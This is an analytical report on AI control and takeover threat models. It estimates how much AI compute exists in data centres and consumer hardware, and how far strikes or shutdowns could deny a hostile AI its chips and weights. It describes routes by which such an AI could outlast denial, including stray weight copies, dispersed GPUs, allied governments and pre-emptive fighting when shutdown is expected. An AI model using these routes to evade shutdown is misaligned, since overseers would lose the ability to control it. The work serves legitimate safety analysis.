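# How dispersed computing power and copied model weights weaken the human ability to deny a hostile AI its hardware

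## What it means to deny an AI its computing power

AI models run on physical machines. The largest run in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips, and a model stops when its chips lose power. A hostile AI is an AI system, or a group of them, that pursues goals against people and outside their control. Because it depends on machines, people could threaten to destroy or disconnect them. Denial capacity is the human ability to do this by taking away computing power, electricity, networks or the file that holds the model.

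People's denial capacity depends on where the AI chips and copies of the model are. A government can threaten almost everything a hostile AI has if nearly all the chips are in a few known buildings, but only part of it if chips and copies of the model are spread across homes, offices and cars. The central infrastructure is the large data centres, with their power and network links. Residual capacity is whatever a hostile AI could still run, train or store after that infrastructure is destroyed.

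### Weights, training and compute

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, released by Meta in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk. Meta published the file for anyone to download, which makes Llama an open-weight model. The developers of most of the strongest models keep their weights private. Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it without its developer's help.

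Training produces or improves the weights. The model predicts pieces of text, a program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over trillions of words. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Meta spent about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on Llama 3.1 405B, using up to 16,000 chips at once. Those chips had to exchange results at every step before any could continue, which is why developers put training chips close together and connect them with very fast links.

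Running the finished model, which is called inference, takes far less computation than training it. Producing one token, a word or a piece of a word, takes roughly two operations per weight, so about 810 billion FLOP for Llama. The computation used to train Llama would be enough for it to produce some 47 trillion tokens. Separate copies of a model can also run independently, so inference spreads over many machines much more easily than training does.

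Compute is computing power for AI, counted in chips or in operations per second. The usual unit is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 1,000 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the precision common in training. One H100 running continuously at that rate would need about 1,200 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. Since stocks mix many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100, at about 312 trillion FLOP per second, counts as roughly a third of an H100. The conversion leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both matter a lot when the hardware is scattered.

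### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act because its expected losses exceed its expected gains. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder, in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), distinguished two ways of doing this. A state can threaten an invader with punishment after the attack, such as the destruction of its cities, or with denial, which means making the attack fail, for example by stopping the invading troops at the border.

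The two kinds of threat differ in size and in credibility. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, sets out a condition that comes from the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to hold when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender responds, C the attacker's cost, R the damage it expects to suffer and B the benefit it hopes for. Put B at 100. If cost and damage together come to 900, the threat works as soon as the attacker sees more than a one-in-ten chance of a response. If they come to only 50, the chance has to exceed two in three. Punishment with nuclear weapons is the case of enormous damage and doubtful response, since a defender who fears retaliation may hold back. Denial usually does less damage, but the attacker has better reason to expect it.

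A threat to destroy an AI's compute is mainly a threat of denial. *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) sorts denial strategies by when and where they frustrate an opponent's military power. The closest fit is "capability elimination", which removes the means of attack before the opponent can use them. Examples in the paper include the Allied commando raids on the heavy-water plants behind the Nazi nuclear programme, and Stuxnet, the cyberweapon with which Israel and the United States sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities. The paper separates denial from attacks on an enemy's leadership, but that distinction is hard to apply to an AI, because the same chips run both the planning and whatever carries out the plans. Denial is also hard to separate from punishment here, and Yamashita notes that Snyder thought that distinction could never be absolutely sharp. Destroying an AI's data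 centres denies it the means of attack, but also punishes it by removing everything they would have produced for its goals.

Still, there is a reason to emphasise denial. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, observes that plain force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, whereas hurting requires a victim with something to lose. It is hard to say what a hostile AI would have to lose. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. A power cut stops a data centre whatever the AI inside it values, but the threat of a power cut works only if the AI foresees the loss and adjusts its conduct. This assumes less about the AI's psychology than it may seem to, because Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats an AI's preferences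 as a summary of what it reliably does, with no claim about inner states.

Suppose a hostile AI could either take power stations, factories and money by force or trade for some of what it needs. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue in their work on legal rights for AI that trade creates value while violence destroys it, so both sides can often do better by bargaining than by fighting (Salib and Goldstein 2026). Denial capacity makes fighting even less attractive to the AI, because an AI that attacks may lose the machines it needs to win. Mohseni counts this ability to inflict losses as one of two sources of human leverage, the other being the AI's dependence on what people supply. The leverage depends on how large the loss is relative to what the AI can produce, so the same strike deters a more capable AI less, unless the damage grows along with the capability.

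The threat also has to be conditional on how the AI behaves. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which human authorities either trust an AI or shut it down pre-emptively, while the AI either cooperates or fights. An AI that is certain it will be shut down whatever it does may as well fight at once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma of this kind, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI anticipates that they may try to shut it down. To deter an AI, people need both the means to destroy its compute and a believable way to show that they will leave it alone if it cooperates.

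### What a strike might be meant to achieve

Denying an AI its compute can mean three different things, and each demands more than the one before.

The least demanding form of denial is to stop the AI from training a stronger successor. Large training runs need thousands of chips constantly exchanging data over weeks or months. If people break up the big clusters, such runs stop, even if millions of weaker machines keep working elsewhere. People therefore need to know only where the hardware fit for large training runs is. Decentralised training, in which many separate machines or sites joined by ordinary internet links train a single model, could undermine this approach. So could better algorithms, which let a smaller cluster do what once required a large one.

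Preventing a successor would be valuable even if the existing AI survived. Goldstein argues that a coming shift in power is itself a cause of war, because the side that expects to be weaker later has a reason to attack now, and the rising side, foreseeing this, has a reason to strike first. More training is one of the main ways an AI would gain power, and one of Goldstein's remedies is a cap on improvements in capability. But a bargain over such a cap is also a bargain over power, because an AI that accepts limits on its own improvement, or an off-switch, accepts a weaker position in every later dispute.

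It is harder to stop the AI from running at scale. A hostile AI would be dangerous largely because many copies could work at the same time, and inference doesn't need a giant cluster. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, with one byte per weight, fits in a single server with eight H100s, and much smaller models run on a laptop. Most of the world's usable AI chips must therefore be in known places, whatever their type and whoever owns them, not just the best training clusters. Success is a matter of degree, since an AI that loses nine-tenths of the compute it can use can still run about a tenth as many copies. That loss might cripple it, or the remaining copies might be plenty, depending on what they can do.

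Removing every copy, by contrast, either succeeds or fails. Stored weights need only a disk, without chips or electricity, and a copy is as good as the original. People would have to find all the copies and also know that they had found them all. If a strike destroyed every large cluster and 90% of all AI chips but missed one disk in a drawer, it would cut the AI's scale to a tenth and, if decentralised training does not work, prevent a successor for the time being. It would not remove the AI for good, because somebody, or some surviving copy, could load the file again once people rebuilt their data centres.

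A threat can deter without achieving all of this. An AI that cares about what it can do over the next ten years could lose a great deal from a strike that leaves its weights intact, while one that is content to wait has less to fear if it expects somebody to rebuild the hardware.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that AI projects are easy to sabotage concerns rival states. In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction. It argues that the first state to control superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, would dominate the others, and that rival states,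 knowing this, watch one another's projects. A state that saw a rival getting close would disable the project, with cyberattacks at first and missiles if necessary. Since every state expects this, none would make an open bid for dominance.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, stresses that MAIM differs greatly from nuclear deterrence because it relies on sabotage beforehand rather than retaliation after an attack. It is deterrence by denial, so it depends on how fragile the saboteur's targets are. A comment defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that states can watch and cripple rival projects because those projects need vast, centralised compute. The commenter grants that AI development may come to need less centralisation, and suggests that states which prefer mutual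 vulnerability might agree to centralise their compute anyway.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt the premise. They argue that states can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere, and that cloud computing and decentralised training are making AI less dependent on particular sites. They also expect a would-be saboteur to hesitate, because a strike on a rival's data centre could start a war. The point about rebuilding is a strong objection to any claim that one strike would be enough. The point about decentralised training describes a trend, and its strength depends on how large a model scattered machines can train. The essay gives no figure for this.

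Arnold also worries about decentralisation, but in the sense that there are many laboratories, some with several worksites, which are hard for spies to follow. This makes it harder to know when to strike, but a strike could still succeed, because a dozen laboratories may rent chips in the same few buildings. Arnold's more damaging point is that chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised much of Washington with R1, a model it had built far more cheaply than its American counterparts. DeepSeek credited better algorithms, among other things.

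MAIM covers only part of what denial might have to do against a hostile AI. It targets training projects and what the commenter describes as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, so it applies to preventing a successor and limiting scale, but not to removing every copy. The commenter counts the theft of a rival's weights as a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two states. Against a hostile AI, theft would make denial harder, because each stolen file is another copy that people would have to find.

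### When the opponent is an AI

A state that loses its leading AI project loses money, time and perhaps people, but a hostile AI that loses a data centre may lose little if another copy is running elsewhere. Most military thinking about denial assumes that an opponent is tied to a particular place, and this assumption fails when the opponent can be copied.

A hostile AI may also run on hardware it doesn't own. The chips may belong to a cloud company, and the same buildings may serve hospitals, banks and the government that is considering the strike. A strike would then badly hurt the people who rely on those services. This weakens the credibility that is usually one of denial's advantages, because a defender may not carry out a threat that would do it serious harm. A government can, however, order data centres on its own soil to shut down without starting a war, which no rival state could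 do. To shut down machines abroad, it needs the consent of other governments or has to run the risks that Wildeford and Delaney describe.

People can also deny an AI its compute slowly, by refusing to maintain the hardware and supply its power. Chips fail, cooling systems leak, power stations need fuel, and for now people do most of this work. Refusing to do it can affect scattered machines as well as central ones, since all of them need electricity and eventually spare parts. Mohseni names two developments that would end this dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that let the supply chain for computing run without people. Even before then, people have to refuse together, because scattered suppliers weaken human leverage much as scattered chips do. In Mohseni's model, if the AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups of people, the groups undercut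 one another until each gets only what it would have had with no agreement.

Goldstein limits the analysis of war and bargaining to AI of roughly human-level power, reasoning that a dramatically stronger system would have little to fear from a fight. Denial capacity therefore matters for an AI that would still lose something if its data centres were shut down.

An estimate of that capacity has to start with the data centres, which hold most AI chips, and with how much of their compute a strike would remove and for how long. Consumer hardware and edge devices (computers outside data centres, such as phones, cars and factory controllers, that can run AI locally) also help to set the scale at which a hostile AI could carry on. The location of the copies of its weights determines whether it would have anything to run on those machines, and progress in decentralised training determines whether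 it could build a successor. Means other than a strike of reaching dispersed machines may reduce the compute left to the AI. The last two questions are how that remaining compute would affect the AI's choice between trading with people and seizing what they have, and whether the proposals to keep compute and weights concentrated would change the answer.

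## Counting the compute in data centres and what a strike on it would achieve

### The world stock of AI chips

Chip makers often don't publish their sales volumes, so analysts have to infer how much AI compute exists. The most complete public count comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that uses earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates for five suppliers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put total sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. Most of the increase is one more quarter of sales, since the May article gives about 16 million for the end of September 2025.

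Chips take time to install after a sale, and nobody outside the industry knows exactly how long. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the lag was three months, or about 12 million if it was six. Between a fifth and two-fifths of all the AI compute ever sold was therefore still with server makers, in transit or in unfinished buildings. A strike on working data centres would miss most of that hardware, and its owners could install it in replacement data centres.

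Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that world compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google. If the stock of 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 also grew 2.6-fold in a year, it would reach 31 to 42 million by the end of 2026.

Counting data centres gives a similar figure. In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. With cooling and other overheads they could draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The five largest sites have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing capacity, and at that ratio all 99 would hold about 17 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the listed sites contain 46% of the world's running AI compute,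 which implies a world total of about 37 million, or somewhat less because older sites get less computing out of each megawatt. The two estimates aren't independent, since the 46% is based on chip sales. A working figure of 35 million is consistent with both.

The H100-equivalent is a rough unit because Epoch compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which can differ a lot from their speed at a particular job. By Epoch's estimate, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The unit therefore understates how useful newer chips would be to a hostile AI. Destroying a given number of H100-equivalents in the newest data centres would reduce its ability to run copies of itself more than destroying the same number in older ones.

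### Owners and places

At the end of 2025, five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

Computing power is far more concentrated by owner than by location. Epoch AI's site-by-site table listed 13 working Google campuses at the end of May 2026, with a total of about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Five months earlier, Google already owned about three times that much. Most of the rest must have been in places the table didn't cover, such as older or smaller Google data centres and buildings run by other companies.

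The ownership figures matter more for ordering a shutdown than for planning a missile strike. If the five hyperscalers all obeyed an order to switch off, 29% of the compute would still be running. To shut down 90% of the compute, people would also have to switch off two-thirds of the rest, which belongs to a much longer list of companies, universities and governments.

Finding the compute that the leading AI developers use would not be enough. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These add up to 6.1 million, probably less than half of what was running. The rest did other work, such as choosing posts for social media feeds or running open-weight models, but much of that hardware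 could also run a hostile AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any given building is often secret.

No single site holds much of the world's computing power. Just before the end of 2025, the largest was an Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of what was running worldwide, assuming chips take three months to install. In late November 2026, the largest was Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, with almost 1.5 million, or about 4% of the world total of 35 million. The five largest sites together held 4.9 million, about 14%. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than the world total is growing, so the biggest sites are slowly gaining share.

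### How many sites a strike would have to hit

If a strike destroyed all 99 of the listed data centres, more than half of the world's AI compute would survive, on Epoch AI's central estimate. How many more sites a strike would have to destroy to remove half depends on the size of those Epoch hasn't found. Epoch warns that many of them are smaller than 100 megawatts and that together they could hold a significant amount of compute.

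If the listed sites' 15.7 gigawatts is 46% of the world total, the total is about 34 gigawatts, and removing 90% of it means removing about 31. Even if all the listed sites were removed, about 15 of those 31 gigawatts would have to come from other sites. That would take roughly 150 more sites if they average 100 megawatts, or 300 if they average 50. The table repeats this calculation for other shares and site sizes. It includes the 99 listed sites and treats compute as proportional to electrical capacity.

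| Share of world AI compute removed | Sites to hit if unlisted sites average 100 MW | If they average 50 MW | If they average 25 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 115 | about 125 | about 155 |
| 70% | about 180 | about 265 | about 425 |
| 90% | about 250 | about 400 | about 700 |

For the lower shares, the uncertainty in Epoch's 46% affects the number of sites needed more than the choice of column does. The 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79%. If the true figure is 79%, destroying the 99 listed sites would be more than enough to remove 70% of the world's compute, and destroying another 20 to 45 would bring the loss to 90%. If it is 30%, removing even half the compute would take 200 to 300 sites. The table also ignores errors in both directions. Attackers who knew about a large unlisted site would choose it over a small listed one, which lowers the number of sites needed, while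 older unlisted sites have less compute per megawatt, which raises it.

A single site can also contain several buildings. Epoch AI treats buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. The industry newsletter *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking with wider boundaries, in which each of the top two sites, Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, includes several campuses. Wider boundaries shorten the list of sites without changing the number of buildings.

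Smaller owners add many sites but little compute. The European Union, for example, has a planned network of 19 publicly backed "AI factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, and five proposed "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each, according to the think tank interface. At those sizes, the 24 sites would hold about a million H100-equivalents, less than 3% of today's stock. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private companies' AI supercomputers had outpaced those of governments and universities. Publicly owned machines therefore matter mostly because they are numerous and under many different authorities. A separate database in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists more than 500 clusters and supercomputers, though it doesn't show how many of them a strike on the big campuses would also destroy.

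China has large data centres, but none as large as the American ones. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's. Chips smuggled into China are harder to locate. Researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in 2024. That is a tiny part of the world stock, but Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its count of Chinese compute.

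Chinese companies and SpaceXAI owned about 8 of the 29 percentage points of the world's compute that the hyperscalers didn't own at the end of 2025. The other 21 points amounted to about 4 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind used together at the time. Some of this compute belonged to specialist clouds such as CoreWeave, and some to a category that Epoch can only label "Other". An attempt to remove 90% of the world's compute would have to include some of these owners, although an attempt to remove half could ignore them.

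### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

There is now some evidence of what an attack does to a data centre. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes the attack as part of Iran's response to the American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. Amazon confirmed the hits and said that the drones had damaged the structure of the buildings and disrupted their power, and that in some cases water used to fight the fires had caused more damage (Fortune, 2026).

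The effect on customers was larger than the number of buildings would suggest. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that it keeps apart so that a failure in one leaves the others working. Moho Amer (2026) reported in *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* that the strikes affected two of the three zones in the Emirates. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual redundancy failed because the attack damaged several sites at once.

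Recovery was slow. Two days after the attack, AWS had fully restored a few services, but more than a dozen others were still disrupted, and it was telling customers to expect a prolonged recovery. On 30 April it said that neither region could yet support customers' applications. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year and that AWS had suspended billing in the meantime. Amazon had ample money and strong reason to hurry, although it was repairing buildings in a region at war.

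The case is encouraging for denial capacity in one way. A few hits took a cloud region out of use for months, including a zone that the drones had apparently left standing. Losing part of a connected system can make the rest useless for a time, so counting the surviving chips may overstate the computing power available straight after a strike. But a cloud region has to run thousands of customers' applications reliably. A copy of an AI model may need only one working server with power, so the same damage could leave it running. No public figures exist for how many AI chips the Gulf sites held or lost, and the event is weak evidence about a strike on a purpose-built AI campus many times larger.

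### A model of strikes between states

The Gulf attack hit three sites. A 2026 strike model covering the United States and China estimates the effects of a state attacking dozens, including how long this would delay a rival's progress to superintelligence. It is the most detailed public attempt to quantify the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the regime in which states sabotage each other's bids for dominance.

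The model's target is the amount of computation a country would need to train a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. It measures this in "effective" operations, so a better algorithm counts as extra compute. It takes the growth in the world's chips from a published forecast, and their distribution among sites from Epoch AI's databases of clusters and data centres. Those databases hold little on China, so the model takes China's share from separate estimates of supply and demand, which put it at about 14% of world compute. It lowers this to 9% by the date of the strike, assuming the United States has partly closed off smuggling and other routes. It uses another published model to convert compute into software progress. The strike removes some of the compute, and the delay is the extra time the country needs to reach the target.

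In its minimal scenario, the attacker strikes either the largest data centres or the factories that make and package AI chips. In the medium scenario, the attacker strikes both. In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of the country's compute and then, every month, 90% of whatever the country adds.

A single strike on the data centres does surprisingly little, even when it destroys 90% of the compute, because so much new compute is on its way. The growth figures above show why. Suppose the stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, a strike removes a share d, and every planned addition still arrives on time. After t years, the stock as a multiple of its size before the strike is

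2.6^t − d

The stock returns to its old size when 2.6^t = 1 + d, where t is the number of years since the strike and d is the fraction destroyed. This takes about eight months after the loss of 90% and five months after the loss of half. A year after a 90% strike, the stock is 1.7 times its old size, compared with 2.6 times had there been no strike. After two years, it is only 13% smaller than it would have been.

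Attacks on chip factories have longer-lasting effects because they reduce the supply of new chips. In the strike model, the largest delay from such an attack is nearly ten times the delay from hitting data centres alone. These attacks work best early, because closing the factories does little to a country that has already installed most of the chips it needs. The attacker then has to target data centres again. The medium strike adds little to the peak delay but stays effective for longer. The maximal scenario delays the target most, since it removes the installed chips and nearly all of their replacements. But no scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

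The country under attack can also pool its surviving compute. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of it to the leading AI company, which spends it all on research. This nearly offsets the effect of a medium strike. After an attack on chip factories alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. OpenAI's figures make this more plausible. At the end of 2025 it used about 11% of the world's running compute, and Epoch AI estimates that only about half of that went to research and training. If a strike destroyed 90% of the world's compute and OpenAI received nine-tenths of the rest, it would have 9% of the old total for research, compared with 5 or 6% before. The strike model uses national totals, which would make OpenAI's original share somewhat larger, but the company would probably still have more research compute after the strike.

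Replacement would be slower than the formula implies if the attack destroyed buildings as well as chips. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the largest sites. But many other sites are under construction at any given time, and an attack on working data centres would leave those standing. Epoch AI puts the cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, so replacing all 99 listed sites would cost about $600 billion. It expected the industry's spending on chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, enough to cover that cost.

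Whether anyone would pay is less certain. The model's results assume that a government commits whatever it takes to stay on schedule, but its documentation says investors and insurers would be wary of putting billions into buildings that an enemy has shown it will bomb. The model may also make the attacker's job look too easy, since it places most of a country's compute in a few dozen sites. The estimate above is higher, at more than 100 sites for half of the world's compute. This is partly because it covers every country, but differences in the data probably matter more. The model extrapolates from databases that record large facilities best, so it will tend to miss the small sites that make the last part of a strike so long.

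### What changes when the target is a hostile AI

The strike model's pessimistic result depends on the defender rebuilding. A state can order chips, pour concrete and connect power stations. A hostile AI could do this only by controlling, paying or persuading the companies that do the work. After a strike, people could decline to replace what they had destroyed, and the stock would then stay where the strike left it. At the current rate of growth, removing half of the world's AI compute would set the stock back nine months, and removing 90% would set it back about 2.4 years, to its size in mid-2024.

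The model's most extreme scenario, destroying 90% of a rival's new compute every month, is the hardest to carry out against a state because it requires a permanent bombing campaign. It could be the easiest to carry out against a hostile AI, because people might only have to leave new chips uninstalled.

Keeping the data centres empty would still be hard. More than a billion people use AI, and the companies that own the chips would lose a lot of money every month the buildings stayed empty. A government that kept its data centres dark while a rival refilled its own would also fear falling behind, which is the same fear that drives rebuilding in the strike model. People would have to trust one another not to rebuild, or find a way to rebuild that kept the AI out.

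A second assumption, that the chips can be pooled, mostly fails for a hostile AI. A government can commandeer chips by law and get their owners' help, but a hostile AI has no such authority, and owners who knew it was using their machines would switch them off. Pooling matters much more for training than for inference, so difficulty pooling chips does more to stop an AI from building a successor than from running at scale.

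Algorithmic progress is the main reason the model's delays stay short, and it still matters when the opponent is an AI. A strike doesn't undo what researchers have already discovered. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise notes that better algorithms and hardware don't depend on big clusters in particular places. If a hostile AI could do research on its remaining compute, it would need less and less compute to train a successor. The three-year limit could then apply to an AI as well, even if people built nothing.

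Other parts of the comparison favour the AI. The strike model measures the delay before superintelligence arrives, but people facing a hostile AI would also want to know how much of the existing one was still running. A strike that destroyed 90% of the 35 million H100-equivalents would leave 3.5 million, slightly more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind together used at the end of 2025. If a strike destroyed only the 99 listed sites, about 19 million would remain, which is more than the whole world was running at the end of 2025. These are upper limits on the AI's remaining capacity in data centres, since most of the surviving machines would be doing something else or their owners would have disconnected them. But rapid growth has made destroying a given percentage less reassuring, because the 10% that survives a strike today is more compute than the 10% that would have survived a year ago.

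To stop a hostile AI from running, and not just from training, people would also need a longer target list, covering all the hundreds of sites in the count. *Against racing to AGI* describes a state that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced AI there, and so risks nuclear war without stopping the training. An AI that can run in many places at once would be even harder to locate, and people might have to shut down many data centres that aren't running it to be confident of having reached those that are.

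Governments could do much of this without missiles, by ordering shutdowns at home. That matters because the countries leading in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out. A hostile AI is a danger to both governments, so each has a reason to give the order. Most of the sites on Epoch's list are in the United States, so an American shutdown would reach a large part of the world's known AI compute without crossing a border, and with less permanent damage than drones did in the Gulf. The owners could turn the machines back on, which makes the order easier to give but also easier to reverse too soon.

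All of this assumes that people are united against the AI. A government might help it because it thinks it controls the AI, or because it prefers an alliance with the AI to defeat by a rival. A company might not realise that it was working for the AI. In those cases the AI would have a partner with money, legal authority, construction crews and chips on order, and the strike model's results would again apply almost unchanged.

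## Counting consumer and edge hardware and what it can run

A strike that destroyed every large data centre would still leave the computers in people's homes, offices and pockets. Many of them contain graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw images for games and are also good at the arithmetic AI models need. These machines far outnumber the world's AI chips, but most can't hold a capable model, and a hostile AI would control only some of those that can.

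A rough estimate of the compute outside data centres multiplies four numbers:

usable compute = N × m × s × a

where N is the number of devices, m the share with enough memory for the model, s the speed of each device as a fraction of an H100, and a the share that is switched on, online and idle at the same moment. The choice of model matters a great deal, because it determines how much memory is enough.

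### What fits in memory

To run a model at a useful speed, a device has to hold the weights, which engineers also call parameters, in fast memory. The space they need is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Rounding each of a model's parameters from the usual 16 bits to 4, a form of compression called quantisation, cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. At 4 bits, a model with 40 billion parameters takes 20 GB and fits on Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. A model with one trillion parameters takes 500 GB and needs at least 16 such cards. The largest open-weight model in July 2026 was Kimi-K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which at 4 bits take 1.4 terabytes and need at least 44 cards.

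These are minimum figures, because a running model also needs working memory for the text it has read and written. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens of text and 2 GB for supporting software, and it counts 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of the formula's 0.5. On those assumptions, the largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters on a 32 GB card, 27 billion on a 24 GB card and 12 billion on a 16 GB card.

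Longer texts lower these limits. Epoch notes that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which increases working memory to about 16 GB. That would reduce the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters on the 32 GB card and 11 billion on the 24 GB card. Engineers can shrink the working memory, but an agent that works on a task for hours may have to keep track of far more than 20,000 tokens, so a card that can run a model to answer an exam question may not have enough memory to run it on a long task.

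Some newer models need a lot of memory but little arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, the whole network has to be in memory, but each token passes through only a small part of it. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that a version with most of its parameters stored at about 2 bits each takes 81 GB. That is too much for any gaming card, but it fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory.

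### How many devices there are

Gaming cards are the easiest devices to count, because market researchers track their sales. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, puts shipments at 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of 50 million a year. Peddie forecasts 193 million cards in use in 2030, with a decline of 2.5% a year from 2025. If that rate applies to the number in use, there were about 220 million in 2025. But the forecasts change a lot from quarter to quarter. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, expected only 152 million cards in use by 2029. A low case of 150 million and a high case of 220 million are reasonable bounds for the number in use now.

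The best evidence on memory comes from Valve's monthly survey of the computers used by customers of Steam, its online game shop. In July 2026, 25.9% of users had 16 GB of graphics memory and 5.43% had 24 GB, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026) reports that 36% had 16 GB or more and 47% had 8 GB or less. A few months earlier, TweakTown's *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB* (2026) put the share with at least 24 GB at 6.19%. By the figures in The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026), only 0.41% of users had a 32 GB RTX 5090 in April, which would mean 600,000 to 900,000 cards worldwide.

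Applying Steam's shares to all the world's cards is risky. Gamers probably buy better cards than offices do, so the shares may be too high. But the survey also includes graphics built into a computer's main processor (TweakTown, 2026), which may pull the shares down. The monthly changes are even less reliable. TechRadar reports that only 6.8% of users had 16 GB in August 2025, so the share rose by 19 percentage points in eleven months. In a stock of 200 million cards, that would mean 38 million new 16 GB cards, or almost nine-tenths of all the cards shipped in that period. At least part of the jump must come from changes in who answered the survey.

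The RTX 5090 performs about 210 trillion operations per second at the precision common in training, a fifth of an H100's speed. Many cards with 16 or 24 GB of memory are closer to a tenth of the H100's speed, and some are slower. Nobody measures what share of these cards is idle and online at any time, so the 10% and 50% in the table are guesses.

High-memory desktop computers are harder to count. The best-known are Apple's, in which the main processor and graphics processor share one large pool of memory. Apple doesn't publish unit sales, and there is no public count of computers by memory size. The table is based on an assumed 1 million to 20 million machines with at least 64 GB of memory, each with an assumed 2 to 5% of an H100's speed.

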